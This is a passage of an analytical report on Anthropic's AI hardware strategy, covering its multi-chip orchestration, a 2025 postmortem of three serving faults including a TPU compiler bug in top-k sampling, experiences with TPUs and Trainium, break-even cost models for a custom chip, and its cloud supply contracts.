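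Anthropic's needs are also unusual, so a chip that suits it well can still frustrate most other users. A Trainium chip has several cores, and a setting called LNC controls how many of them the software treats as one. According to SemiAnalysis, expert kernel engineers at Amazon and Anthropic want groups of one or two, while most researchers would need groups of eight before adopting the chip widely. Amazon did not plan to support groups of eight until mid-2026.

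### Dividing the work among chips

Anthropic has built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", which assigns workloads to all four kinds of hardware across the different cloud providers, Forlini reports from the company's S-1. Anthropic says that building it took "years of significant investment", and that it lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier.

Anthropic has not published the rules the software follows or the amount it saves, and it wrote the description for prospective shareholders. But the claim of years of work is plausible, because a scheduler can send a job only to chips for which engineers have already written kernels and tested the model. Anthropic had to do the work Brown called a "huge cost" for each type of chip before the scheduler could use it.

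### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic aims to give users answers of the same quality whichever chip produces them, but it fell short in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults, two of which occurred only on TPUs.

| Fault | Chips | Effect | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Not tied to one type | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 18 September |
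| Wrong configuration | TPUs | Stray foreign characters and broken code from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler error | TPUs | Wrong choice of token in Haiku 3.5, probably in Opus 3 and possibly in Sonnet 4 | From 25 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) |

The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for conversations of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The system also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong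 servers.

The second fault came from a setting meant to make the TPU servers faster. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters.

### How a compiler error changed the next token

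Claude writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, the software first ranks the tokens by probability and keeps only as many of the top ones as it takes to reach a combined probability of, typically, 99% or 99.9%. Engineers call this top-p sampling. Claude is too large for one TPU and runs on dozens, so the chips have to exchange data to produce the ranking.

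In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The models calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the part of the TPU that handled them works natively with 32-bit numbers, and Google's compiler, XLA, converted some of the steps to 32 bits to save time. As a result, different steps could identify different tokens as the most probable.

An invented example shows how such a mismatch can remove a token. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010. The 16-bit format has no value between 0.4004 and 0.4023, so the probability rounds to 0.4004. One step computes the maximum in 32 bits and gets 0.4010. The next step keeps only tokens whose probability is at least this maximum, but it uses the 16-bit values, so it discards the most likely token because 0.4004 is less than 0.4010.

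Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to remove the disagreement and deleted the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a more serious error. The TPU software used *approximate top-k*, which quickly finds the *k* most probable tokens but may make mistakes near the bottom of the list, where they hardly matter. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

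Losing that token does the most harm when its probability is close to 100%. If the right token has a probability of 97% and is lost, the software has to choose among tokens with a combined probability of 3%.

Anthropic sent Google's compiler engineers a short program that reproduced the error but gave correct results on an ordinary CPU. Anthropic also switched from an approximate to an exact method of finding the top tokens and ran more of the steps in 32 bits, accepting a small loss of efficiency. During the investigation, its engineers found that the exact method had become much faster than it once was, so there was less reason to use the approximate one.

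### Why the faults lasted six weeks

The compiler error appeared intermittently, for reasons unrelated to the request. It depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. When complaints increased sharply on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with the routine change made that day. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models only on 12 September,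 eight days after it had reversed the faulty code for Haiku 3.5.

Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who thought Anthropic had missed a simpler remedy. He was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks that would run whenever someone changed the code.

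InfoQ also quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, a competitor with its own chips, who wondered whether using three hardware platforms was worth the harm to development speed and customers' experience. The evidence supports only part of his objection. A company that used only TPUs could have met the same compiler error, and the routing fault had no stated connection with the type of chip. But using three platforms made the complaints harder to interpret and required Anthropic to check every change on each one. The two TPU faults didn't affect customers on Amazon's and Google's clouds, though Anthropic doesn't explain why.

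Anthropic's account is credible because the company had little to gain from exaggerating its own failures. The account leaves out how much time engineers spent and what share of requests the TPU faults spoiled, so it can't be used to measure how much trouble the faults caused. It also gives no reason to think TPUs are less reliable than Trainium or GPUs, because Anthropic has published no comparable history for those chips.

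### Other companies on TPUs

Google trained the AI model it released in November 2025 on its own chips instead of Nvidia's, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. That confirms that TPUs can produce a frontier model, but Google's researchers can get help from the engineers who write the TPU compiler, so an outside customer's experience is more informative. Apple said in a 2024 technical paper that it trained the larger of its Apple Intelligence language models on 8,192 fourth-generation TPUs and the smaller one on 2,048 v5p chips. This shows that the chips were good enough for Apple's purposes, but Apple didn't publish a comparison with GPUs that would show whether they were better.

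Apple built its training software on JAX, a Google programming library that suits TPUs well. Willison (2025), in *17th September 2025*, noticed from the code in the postmortem that Anthropic also uses JAX in the software that serves Claude. Most AI researchers write in PyTorch instead, and TPUs have been harder for them to adopt.

Google also kept the TPU compiler's code private, which SemiAnalysis called the critical obstacle to a serious alternative to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Without the code, a customer who suspects a compiler bug can only build a small example of the error and send it to Google, as Anthropic did.

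Google built TorchTPU with Meta to address the PyTorch problem. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* says customers can move existing PyTorch code with minimal changes. In September 2026 TorchTPU was still in a private test, and SemiAnalysis expected Google to open it to everyone around October. At that time, release-day support for new models in vLLM and SGLang, the two most widely used open-source programs for serving models, was concentrated on Nvidia chips, so TPU users could expect to wait longer.

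### Start-ups on early Trainium

Early reports from Trainium's other customers were mostly bad. Among Amazon's largest cloud customers, use of Trainium was 0.5% of the use of Nvidia's GPUs, and use of Inferentia, Amazon's inference chip, was 2.7%, according to an internal Amazon document from April 2024 that Business Insider obtained and Semafor quotes. The problems included "compatibility gaps" and trouble moving projects from Nvidia's platform, according to other internal documents described in Entrepreneur's version of the story.

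telecomlive's *Amazon “grateful” on customer feedback on its AI chips vs Nvidia’s* recounts a 2025 Business Insider report on further internal documents. According to the documents, the language model developer Cohere had found both the first Trainium and Trainium2 slower than Nvidia's H100. Cohere also complained that access to Trainium2 was extremely limited and that the service often broke down. Amazon was investigating but had made little progress. It said publicly that it was grateful for the feedback.

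These complaints are strong evidence because Amazon recorded them for its own use and had no reason to make its chips look worse than they were. They date from when Anthropic was preparing to use Trainium2 on an enormous scale. The two experiences are compatible because Anthropic had Amazon's close attention and kernel engineers who could work directly with the instruction set, while a smaller customer had to rely on the standard software.

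Amazon has since improved that software. PyTorch users expect each operation to run as the program reaches it, but Amazon's older PyTorch support collected operations into a batch and compiled them together. Researchers had to add special commands throughout their code to control this. Chen and Patel explain that this mattered less for inference, where a model's design changes slowly, than for research, where people constantly try new designs and need many different operations to work. According to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon challenges Nvidia’s software advantage with new tool*, Amazon released an open-source public beta of TorchNeuron in October 2026, which runs ordinary PyTorch code on Trainium after a basic configuration change.

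Chen and Patel's engineers had used TorchNeuron on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks and liked it. They preferred Amazon's profiler, a tool that shows what each part of the chip is doing, to Nvidia's and AMD's. They also ran into a couple of bugs and considered the system far less mature than CUDA. Perloff reports in *Amazon’s Nvidia Alternative Starts Winning Over AI Developers* that smaller developers have begun to consider moving more work to Trainium because of the better software.

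Pulse 2.0's *Amazon Trainium Gains Traction Among World Model AI Startups* mentions two satisfied customers that Amazon chose as examples. Decart uses Trainium for real-time video, and Splash Music cut its training costs by up to 50%, though that figure means little without knowing which hardware Splash Music used before. Chen and Patel's mixed verdict is more convincing, though two weeks is too short to learn how often the chips fail.

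### What a fifth type of chip would add

Anthropic already supports four kinds of accelerator and has discussed renting Microsoft's chips, according to The Information. Its own chip would be at least the fifth kind. If each kind required the same amount of software work, supporting a fifth kind would increase Anthropic's total by 25%.

The real increase would probably be larger, because Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD provide compilers, drivers and profilers with their chips. Anthropic would have to write these for its own chip or pay a partner to do so, and then test them. Amazon devotes up to 80,000 processor cores to automatic quality checks on Trainium, according to Chen and Patel. Anthropic would also be the chip's only user, so no other customer could find errors first. The error in approximate top-k remained in Google's compiler until Anthropic changed its sampling code, even though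 the compiler had many users.

In other ways, Anthropic's own chip would be easier to support than the ones it rents. Its engineers could read all of the compiler's code and would have no instruction set to reverse engineer. They could also skip much of the work that Amazon and Google have had to do, since a chip that only runs Claude doesn't need to be convenient for outside researchers with PyTorch programs. An inference chip would need kernels for only a few models.

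Anthropic could use the orchestration layer to introduce the new chip with a small share of its traffic, and return that traffic to TPUs or GPUs if the answers got worse. OpenAI and Google had less experience of moving one model between so many kinds of hardware when they introduced their first chips. Claude could write many of the kernels, as it did for AMD's MI355X. But the faulty sampling code of August 2025 ran without crashing, and Anthropic's evaluations didn't catch it. Proving that Claude's answers are as good on a new chip as on the old ones may take longer than getting Claude to run there.

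## Cost models: when designing a chip pays

A company that designs its own chip pays for the design and the extra software once, and recovers the money only if the chip makes computing cheaper. It breaks even when

$$C \times f \times s \times L > N$$

where $C$ is its yearly spending on compute, $f$ the share of that spending that moves to the new chip, $s$ the fraction saved on that share, $L$ the number of years of use, and $N$ the design cost.

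Anthropic's compute cost was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which Forlini reports from the prospectus, or $22.4 billion a year at that rate. If the company moved 10% of this spending to its own chip and ran that work 20% more cheaply, it would save about $0.45 billion a year and recover a design cost of $500 million after about 1.1 years of full use. The 10% and 20% are assumptions, since Anthropic has published no targets.

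Chips also arrive gradually. If the share rose steadily from zero to 10% over the first year, Anthropic would need 1.6 years from first deployment to break even. If production started at the end of 2028, as OpenAI's pace roughly implies, Anthropic would break even in mid-2030.

Ten percent would be a large share for a first chip. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, so a chip used only for that would have to handle over 30% of that work. But Anthropic's spending is growing quickly, so a much smaller share could produce the same saving by the time the chip exists. The $2.24 billion of work in the example is about 3% of the $70.7 billion in payments due in the year from 30 September 2026.

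### The two-for-two rule

Magaki and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb for deciding when to design a custom chip in a 2016 paper about data centres full of such chips. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *ASIC Clouds*, a custom chip is likely to save money if the work costs at least twice as much per year on existing hardware as the chip costs to design, and if the new chip does at least twice as much work for the same total cost.

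To check the rule, let $W$ be the yearly cost of the work on existing hardware and $k$ the improvement in cost-effectiveness. The same work then costs $W/k$ on the new chip, and the yearly saving is

$$W\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

With $W = 2N$ and $k = 2$, the saving is $N$, so a company that only just meets both conditions recovers its design cost in one year.

*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of YouTube spending $30 million a year on converting videos between formats. If a chip that cost $10 million to design halved that spending, it would save $15 million a year and repay its design cost in eight months.

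A company can miss one of the conditions and still come out ahead. To break even within a year, it needs $W/N$ to be at least $k/(k-1)$:

| Improvement in cost-effectiveness | Saving | Yearly cost of the work needed, as a multiple of the design cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 9% | 11 |
| 1.25× | 20% | 5 |
| 1.5× | 33% | 3 |
| 2× | 50% | 2 |
| 4× | 75% | 1.3 |

The Anthropic example fails the second condition, because a 20% saving is only a 1.25-fold improvement. But the work costs about 4.5 times as much per year as the design, close to the multiple of 5 in the table. The chip would narrowly miss breaking even in its first year of full use and earn money after that.

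Khazraee and colleagues thought the main obstacle to custom chips was design cost, not performance, because most accelerators in the academic literature beat existing hardware by far more than a factor of two. They therefore recommended older manufacturing processes for many uses. By their figures, moving from a 28-nanometre process to a 16-nanometre one raised the cost of a set of masks from $2.25 million to $5.7 million and cut the energy per operation by more than half. A company with $10 million of computing work a year might reasonably choose the older process for its cheaper masks.

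That advice doesn't suit Anthropic. On $2.24 billion of work a year, a saving of less than 0.2% would cover the extra $3.5 million. Anthropic's chip would also have to compete with GPUs made on the newest processes. At this scale, a few percent of performance is worth more than a large cut in design cost.

### The half-billion-dollar estimate

The $500 million design cost comes from Reuters' April 2026 report on Anthropic's plans, in which unnamed industry sources put the cost of an advanced AI chip at "roughly half a billion dollars", including skilled engineers and the spending needed to avoid manufacturing defects. Reuters gives no breakdown. Gülen's identical figure probably comes from the same report, so it is not independent confirmation.

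Engineers' pay is probably a small part of the total. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021) estimates that a dedicated inference accelerator takes 65 engineer-years, the average for Simba, a research chip, and FSD, Tesla's chip for cars. At the top of Anthropic's salary range for chip engineers, that work would cost about $32 million. Adding 65% for benefits and supplies, as Khazraee and colleagues do, brings it to $52 million. A current chip with HBM and fast links needs more work than Simba or FSD, but tripling the labour would still leave over $300 million for partners, licences, tools and masks.

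Reuters' sources may also have left out some large costs:

- **Software.** *Mozart* (2025), a paper on designing chips from smaller dies, counts adapting and optimising software as a one-time cost, along with masks, licences and test hardware.
- **Revisions.** If the first version has a serious fault, the owner has to buy at least some new masks and pay its team for several more months.
- **The next generation.** Nvidia will release a better GPU, and the owner has to start another design to keep up.
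- **Prepaid capacity.** Foundries and memory makers may want commitments long before they deliver. The owner gets chips for this money, so it isn't a design cost, but it could lose much of it if the design fails.

How often Anthropic designs a new chip could change the result most. If it released one every year, as Google now does, and each cost $500 million to design, it would spend more on design than the $0.45 billion it saved. It would have to move at least 11.2% of its compute to its own chips to break even. With a new design every two years, it would keep a little under half of the saving.

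Volume matters for the same reason. *Mozart* gives the cost per chip as

$$C_{\text{unit}} = C_{\text{RE}} + \frac{C_{\text{NRE}}}{V}$$

where $C_{\text{RE}}$ is the cost of making one more chip, $C_{\text{NRE}}$ the design cost and $V$ the number made. Over 240,000 chips, roughly the most that OpenAI's proposed Texas installation could hold, a $500 million design adds about $2,100 to each one. Over 10,000 chips, it adds $50,000.

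### How the result changes with the assumptions

The table changes the Anthropic example one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumptions | Yearly saving | Years of full use to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% share, 20% saving, $500 million design | $448 million | 1.1 |
| 5% share | $224 million | 2.2 |
| 25% share | $1,120 million | 0.4 |
| 10% saving | $224 million | 2.2 |
| 40% saving | $896 million | 0.6 |
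| $1 billion design | $448 million | 2.2 |
| $2 billion design | $448 million | 4.5 |
| 5% share, 10% saving, $1 billion design | $112 million | 8.9 |

In most of these cases, the chip recovers its cost within a few years. In the last case, Anthropic would almost certainly replace the chip before recovering the cost, even though none of the three assumptions is extreme.

A delay does no harm in the break-even formula if the chip is simply useful for the same number of years later on. In practice, newer GPUs limit how long it stays competitive. Suppose that Anthropic's chip is worth using for four years from its planned launch date, and that any delay comes out of those four years:

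| Delay | Net gain with a 20% saving | Net gain with a 10% saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.29 billion | $0.40 billion |
| One year | $0.84 billion | $0.17 billion |
| Two years | $0.40 billion | −$0.05 billion |

In the 20% case, each year of delay costs $448 million in lost savings, nearly as much as the design itself, not counting the extra salaries. Delays are common. Microsoft's Braga chip, for example, was delayed.

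The project may also fail altogether. With four years of use and no delay, the chip in the main example would save $1.79 billion, so a design cost of $500 million would be worth risking if the chance of success were at least 28%. At a design cost of $1 billion, the chance would have to be at least 56%. For a company of Anthropic's size, a $500 million design cost is therefore low enough to justify a risky project, if the chip would be about 20% cheaper to use.

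### Where the saving comes from

Much of the saving from an in-house chip comes from paying a smaller margin to another company. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ended 25 October 2026, so making its products cost about 25% of what customers paid. It expects a margin of 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

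The owner of a custom chip usually pays a margin to a design partner instead. Broadcom, one such partner, had adjusted operating income of $20.1 billion on revenue of $29.6 billion in the quarter to 2 August, a margin of 68%, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Under standard accounting rules, its operating margin was 54%, compared with 67% for Nvidia in its latest quarter.

Both of Broadcom's figures cover the whole company, including its software business, so they don't show what it earns on custom chips. They are also operating margins, which are measured after research and overheads. CRN reports that custom chips earn lower margins than Broadcom's other products and that their growth has pulled down its overall margin. Chief executive Hock Tan told analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin".

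Without a published figure, the saving has to rest on an assumption. If a GPU and a custom chip cost the same to make, the buyer of the custom chip saves

$$1-\frac{1-m_G}{1-m_P}$$

of the GPU's price, where $m_G$ is the GPU seller's gross margin and $m_P$ the design partner's. The last column below assumes that accelerators make up half of the total cost of compute and that the other half stays the same.

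| Partner's gross margin | Saving on the chip if Nvidia earns 75% | Saving on the chip if Nvidia earns 71.5% | Saving on all compute if Nvidia earns 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 43% | 25% |
| 60% | 38% | 29% | 19% |
| 70% | 17% | 5% | 8% |

The 20% saving in the Anthropic example is therefore plausible if the partner's margin is about 60%. The saving could be larger, because Broadcom doesn't supply the memory for its customers' chips. An owner that buys HBM directly doesn't pay the partner's margin on it, though a small buyer may pay more for it than Nvidia does.

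These calculations compare a custom chip with Nvidia's GPUs, but Anthropic also rents Google's and Amazon's chips, which can already be cheaper to use. In Ibarra and colleagues' first test, Google's Ironwood was about 18% cheaper per token than Nvidia's B200, so a chip 30% cheaper than the B200 would be only 14% cheaper than Ironwood. Anthropic would save the most by replacing its most expensive capacity first.

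Better performance per watt is the other main source of savings, though it makes little difference to the electricity bill. A Jalapeño system draws about 1,250 watts per chip, which costs under $900 a year at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is little compared with the price of an accelerator.

It matters far more when a company can't get enough power. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is short of data centre power, not money, and that new grid connections take longer to obtain than new accelerators. A more efficient chip then lets the company sell more tokens from the same building. If Anthropic were also short of power and a new chip produced 25% more tokens per watt on a tenth of its serving capacity, total output would rise by 2.5%. At the second quarter's revenue, that would be worth about $1.2 billion a year, more than twice the cost saving in the main example. Anthropic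 would need enough demand to sell all the extra tokens without cutting its prices.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has used the same reasoning to argue against choosing an architecture for its low chip prices. If power is scarce, a cheap but inefficient custom chip could cost its owner more in lost revenue than it saves. Jalapeño avoids this problem because it outperformed Rubin per megawatt.

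Tan, who sells the chip, says Jalapeño can run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU. Elsewhere on the same call, he compared its performance with Nvidia's older Blackwell generation. Jalapeño was only about level with Rubin on cost, though without speculative decoding. The saving could therefore range from half to almost nothing, depending on which GPU the buyer would otherwise use.

### A rival that keeps improving

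Designing a chip takes years, and GPUs get better in the meantime. If the cost per token on the best available GPU falls by a fraction $g$ each year, a chip that would be $k$ times as cost-effective as today's GPU will have an advantage of only

$$k(1-g)^T$$

when it launches $T$ years later. Take a chip that would halve today's costs and a programme of 29 months, as OpenAI planned. If GPU costs fall by 20% a year, the chip will still be 14% cheaper to use than the best GPU at launch. If they fall by 30% a year, it will be 18% more expensive. Improvements of that size are realistic, since Rubin does several times as much work per megawatt as GB200, though the gain per dollar depends on how much more Rubin costs.

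A good design team allows for this by designing its chip to compete with the GPUs it expects at launch. Much of the improvement in GPUs comes from better manufacturing processes and faster memory, which other companies can also buy. Jalapeño and Rubin, for example, both use HBM4 and have processors of about the same size, made on the same generation of TSMC's process. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* likewise lets the company compare its planned chip with a next-generation design instead of the hardware it already has. It would be most useful for Anthropic to compare its chip with the GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips on sale in late 2028, but nobody knows yet how good those will be or what they will cost.

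Nvidia, with a gross margin of 75%, could also cut its prices by 37.5% and still earn a gross margin of 60%. That would remove the price advantage of a custom chip whose design partner also earned 60%.

### Scarce capacity

Owning a chip design doesn't create more foundry capacity or memory. Nvidia's supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer, and a newcomer has to compete with Nvidia for many of the same supplies. Tan told analysts that demand for Broadcom's AI chips exceeds the sales it forecasts for 2027. Memory shortages and unfinished data centres can also delay customers' use of chips Broadcom has already shipped.

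Scarcity reduces $f$, the share of work that moves to the new chip. If Anthropic received only half the chips it wanted, the time to break even in the main example would double to 2.2 years. Its existing contracts have a similar effect, unless it can find another use for the capacity it has already paid for.

A company can also have reason to build a chip if it can't get enough accelerators at any reasonable price. The extra supply would be valuable even if the chip were no cheaper to use. For Anthropic, this holds only if its chip uses manufacturing capacity that wouldn't otherwise have gone to its suppliers, which is more likely at Samsung than at TSMC.

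### Using the project to bargain

A chip project could save money before it produces any chips, because suppliers may offer better terms to a customer who might leave. In the main example, Anthropic still gets 90% of its compute, worth about $20.2 billion a year, from outside suppliers. A 2.5% discount on that would save $504 million a year, enough to repay the entire design cost in one year, even if Anthropic then cancelled the chip.

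For the threat of an in-house chip to win Anthropic lower prices, suppliers would have to believe that the chip will work, that Anthropic can get it made in volume, and that Claude will run well on it. A team of 15 that hasn't taped out a chip is not yet much of a threat. Anthropic's orchestration layer makes it easier to believe that Claude will run well on the chip, but the company hasn't reported any discount because of that layer.

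Anthropic's existing hardware options also weaken the case for adding a fifth. A company that bought only from Nvidia would gain a lot from a credible alternative, whereas Anthropic can already tell Nvidia that it will use more TPUs, or tell Google that it will use more Trainium. While accelerators are scarce, suppliers can refuse a discount and sell to someone else. Anthropic's bargaining position would be strongest if it had working samples of its own chip and the shortage had eased, but by then its existing contracts will have fixed much of its spending.

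## Company accounts and supply contracts

Accounts and contracts record money that companies have received or promised, whereas a cost model has to assume how much a custom chip saves. Amazon earns billions of dollars a year by renting out its own chips, and Google has begun to sell its TPUs as well as rent them out. Anthropic is one of the largest customers for both companies' chips. But neither Amazon nor Google publishes what the same computing would have cost on GPUs, so the saving is uncertain.

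### Amazon's chip revenue

Amazon reports its chip revenue as an annual run rate, which is the latest pace of sales projected over a full year. The rate passed $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to its July results (Amazon, 2026).

| Quarter | Stated annual rate | Chips included |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2025 | Over $10 billion | Trainium and Graviton |
| First of 2026 | Over $20 billion | Trainium, Graviton and Nitro |
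| Second of 2026 | Over $25 billion | "Chips business", with no list |
| Third of 2026 | Over $25 billion | Trainium and Graviton |

The first row comes from Amazon, the second from Converge Digest (2026), and the last from Ehsan's *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (2026). In early December, 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026) still put the rate at over $25 billion.

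None of these figures is for AI chips alone. Graviton is a CPU, and 98% of the thousand largest customers of Amazon's main computing service use it. Nitro is a networking and security chip. Trainium could account for most of the $25 billion or for much less than half. Part of the doubling in early 2026 may come from adding Nitro to the list.

Amazon also reported a run rate of more than $25 billion in July for AWS's AI business. This presumably overlaps with the chip run rate, because a customer who rents Trainium is buying both a chip service and an AI service, so adding the two would count some revenue twice. AWS as a whole had a run rate of $184 billion in the third quarter, so the chips bring in about 14% of its revenue.

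Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has also cited $50 billion a year, which is what the chip business would earn if Amazon sold its chips outright and AWS had to buy them too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Much of that money would come from Amazon itself. A company records the full price of a chip when it sells it, but it records rent over the chip's useful life of five or six years, so a fast-growing rental business reports less revenue than a sales business that ships the same chips.

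Amazon plans to start selling Trainium to other companies in late 2027 but has not named a buyer, a price or a volume. Jassy says that renting a chip through AWS can earn more over its life than selling it, but a sale brings in cash sooner. That would help Amazon, whose free cash flow over the twelve months to September was minus $42.4 billion.

### Amazon's claims about savings

Amazon says customers who used Graviton and Trainium saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter, according to 鲍 (2026) in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Jassy had earlier claimed in his annual letter to shareholders that Trainium offers 30–40% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, according to Rallies' summary in *AWS Trainium Chips Deliver 30-40% Better Performance*.

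Amazon's claims of a $2 billion saving and 30% better price-performance imply nearly the same percentage saving. At a run rate of $25 billion, customers pay about $6.25 billion a quarter. If they saved $2 billion, they would otherwise have paid $8.25 billion, so they saved 24%. A chip with 30% better price-performance does the same work for 1/1.3 of the price, a saving of 23%. Amazon may therefore have calculated the $2 billion from its price-performance figures instead of comparing customers' bills, in which case it is not separate evidence. Some of the saving also comes from Graviton, which replaces other CPUs, not GPUs.

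These are savings for Amazon's customers. Amazon's own gain is the difference between what it pays to make and run a Trainium chip and what it would pay for a GPU that does the same work. Jassy told analysts that owning the chip gives AWS "structural cost advantages" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*), but he gave no amount. AWS's operating margin rose from about 33% to 39% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Cheaper chips could have contributed, but so could higher prices, fuller data centres or a different mix of services.

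TechSpot cites an outside estimate from SemiAnalysis that a Trainium3 chip costs $20,000 to $25,000 and an Nvidia GB200 about $53,000. At those prices, Trainium3 would save money if it did at least half as much work as the GB200.

### Google's TPU sales

For years, customers could use TPUs only in Google's cloud. Google now also places complete TPU systems in customers' data centres and has agreements with Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI to offer them elsewhere. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that sales of these systems were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter of 2026.

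Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in that quarter, but Google has not said how much of that revenue came from TPUs. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said that its ordinary cloud platform produced the vast majority of revenue. That platform includes rented TPUs, so total TPU income must be larger than sales of TPU systems alone.

Kurian counts more than 100 "significant" TPU customers, while *雲端營收翻倍 Google仍燒91億現金*, a Taiwanese news report (黃, 2026), puts the total at nearly 100. According to the report, he named Anthropic, Apple, the trading firms Citadel Securities and Jump Trading, and the California Institute of Technology. Google expects TPU system sales to grow again in the fourth quarter and rise markedly in 2027.

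Google Cloud's operating income roughly tripled, from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). This is good evidence that a cloud business built partly on TPUs can be very profitable, but it doesn't show that TPUs made it more profitable than GPUs would have, because Google Cloud rents out both. Growth is also expensive for a company with its own chips. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in the quarter and had negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion. Its accounts list $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026).

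### What a gigawatt of compute means

AI companies often describe their largest chip deals in gigawatts, which measure how much power the equipment can draw at one time. One gigawatt is a billion watts, enough for about 800,000 Jalapeño chips and their host computers. Running them at full power for a year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $700 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

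A gigawatt measures power, so how much computing it supports depends on the chip. Google's fourth-generation TPU, for example, did 2.7 times as much work per watt as the third. Companies may also count gigawatts differently, since some figures cover only the computers and others include cooling and the rest of the building.

AWS added more than 3.8 gigawatts of capacity in the twelve months to autumn 2025, according to Constellation Research. At that pace, a 5-gigawatt contract would use all the capacity AWS adds in about 16 months.

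### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Two months later, Broadcom identified Anthropic as the customer that had ordered $10 billion worth of TPUs in an earlier quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Broadcom therefore takes some TPU orders directly, so part of what Anthropic pays for Google's chips may appear first in Broadcom's accounts.

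In April 2026, Anthropic signed a larger agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity starting in 2027. Anthropic did not give a price. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts the capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 to 2031. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives 5 gigawatts, which may include capacity that Google provides without Broadcom.

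In the same month, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. The table combines these deals with the minimum payments in Anthropic's amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Main hardware or service | Capacity | Minimum commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
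| Google | TPUs | About 3.5 or 5 gigawatts from 2027, partly through Broadcom | $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | Trainium | Up to 5 gigawatts | $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | Azure cloud services | Not given | $44.9 billion |

Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. Dividing the amounts by the gigawatts would give a misleading price, because the amounts are minimums and Amazon's 5 gigawatts is a maximum.

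The contracts are strong evidence of demand for TPUs and Trainium. Anthropic knows both chips well from running Claude on them, and it has committed at least $231 billion to Google and Amazon. Part of this may pay for storage, networking or other services rather than chips. AWS has a backlog of $578 billion in signed but undelivered orders, and Google Cloud has a backlog of $561 billion. If the backlogs include Anthropic's minimum payments in full, Anthropic accounts for about a fifth of each.

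Google and Amazon have not yet received most of this money. Downing reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute from all suppliers in the first half of 2026. Its commitments to the three cloud companies equal more than 15 years of spending at that rate. The suppliers therefore depend on Anthropic's continued growth, but Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

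Anthropic also still buys Nvidia capacity. It pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for two data centre clusters under a contract that runs to May 2029, though either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Later deals raised the possible total with SpaceX to the $120.5 billion stated in the prospectus. Because the notice period is short, Anthropic could replace this capacity with in-house chips more easily than the capacity covered by its minimum commitments to Google and Amazon.

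### Broadcom's loans to Anthropic

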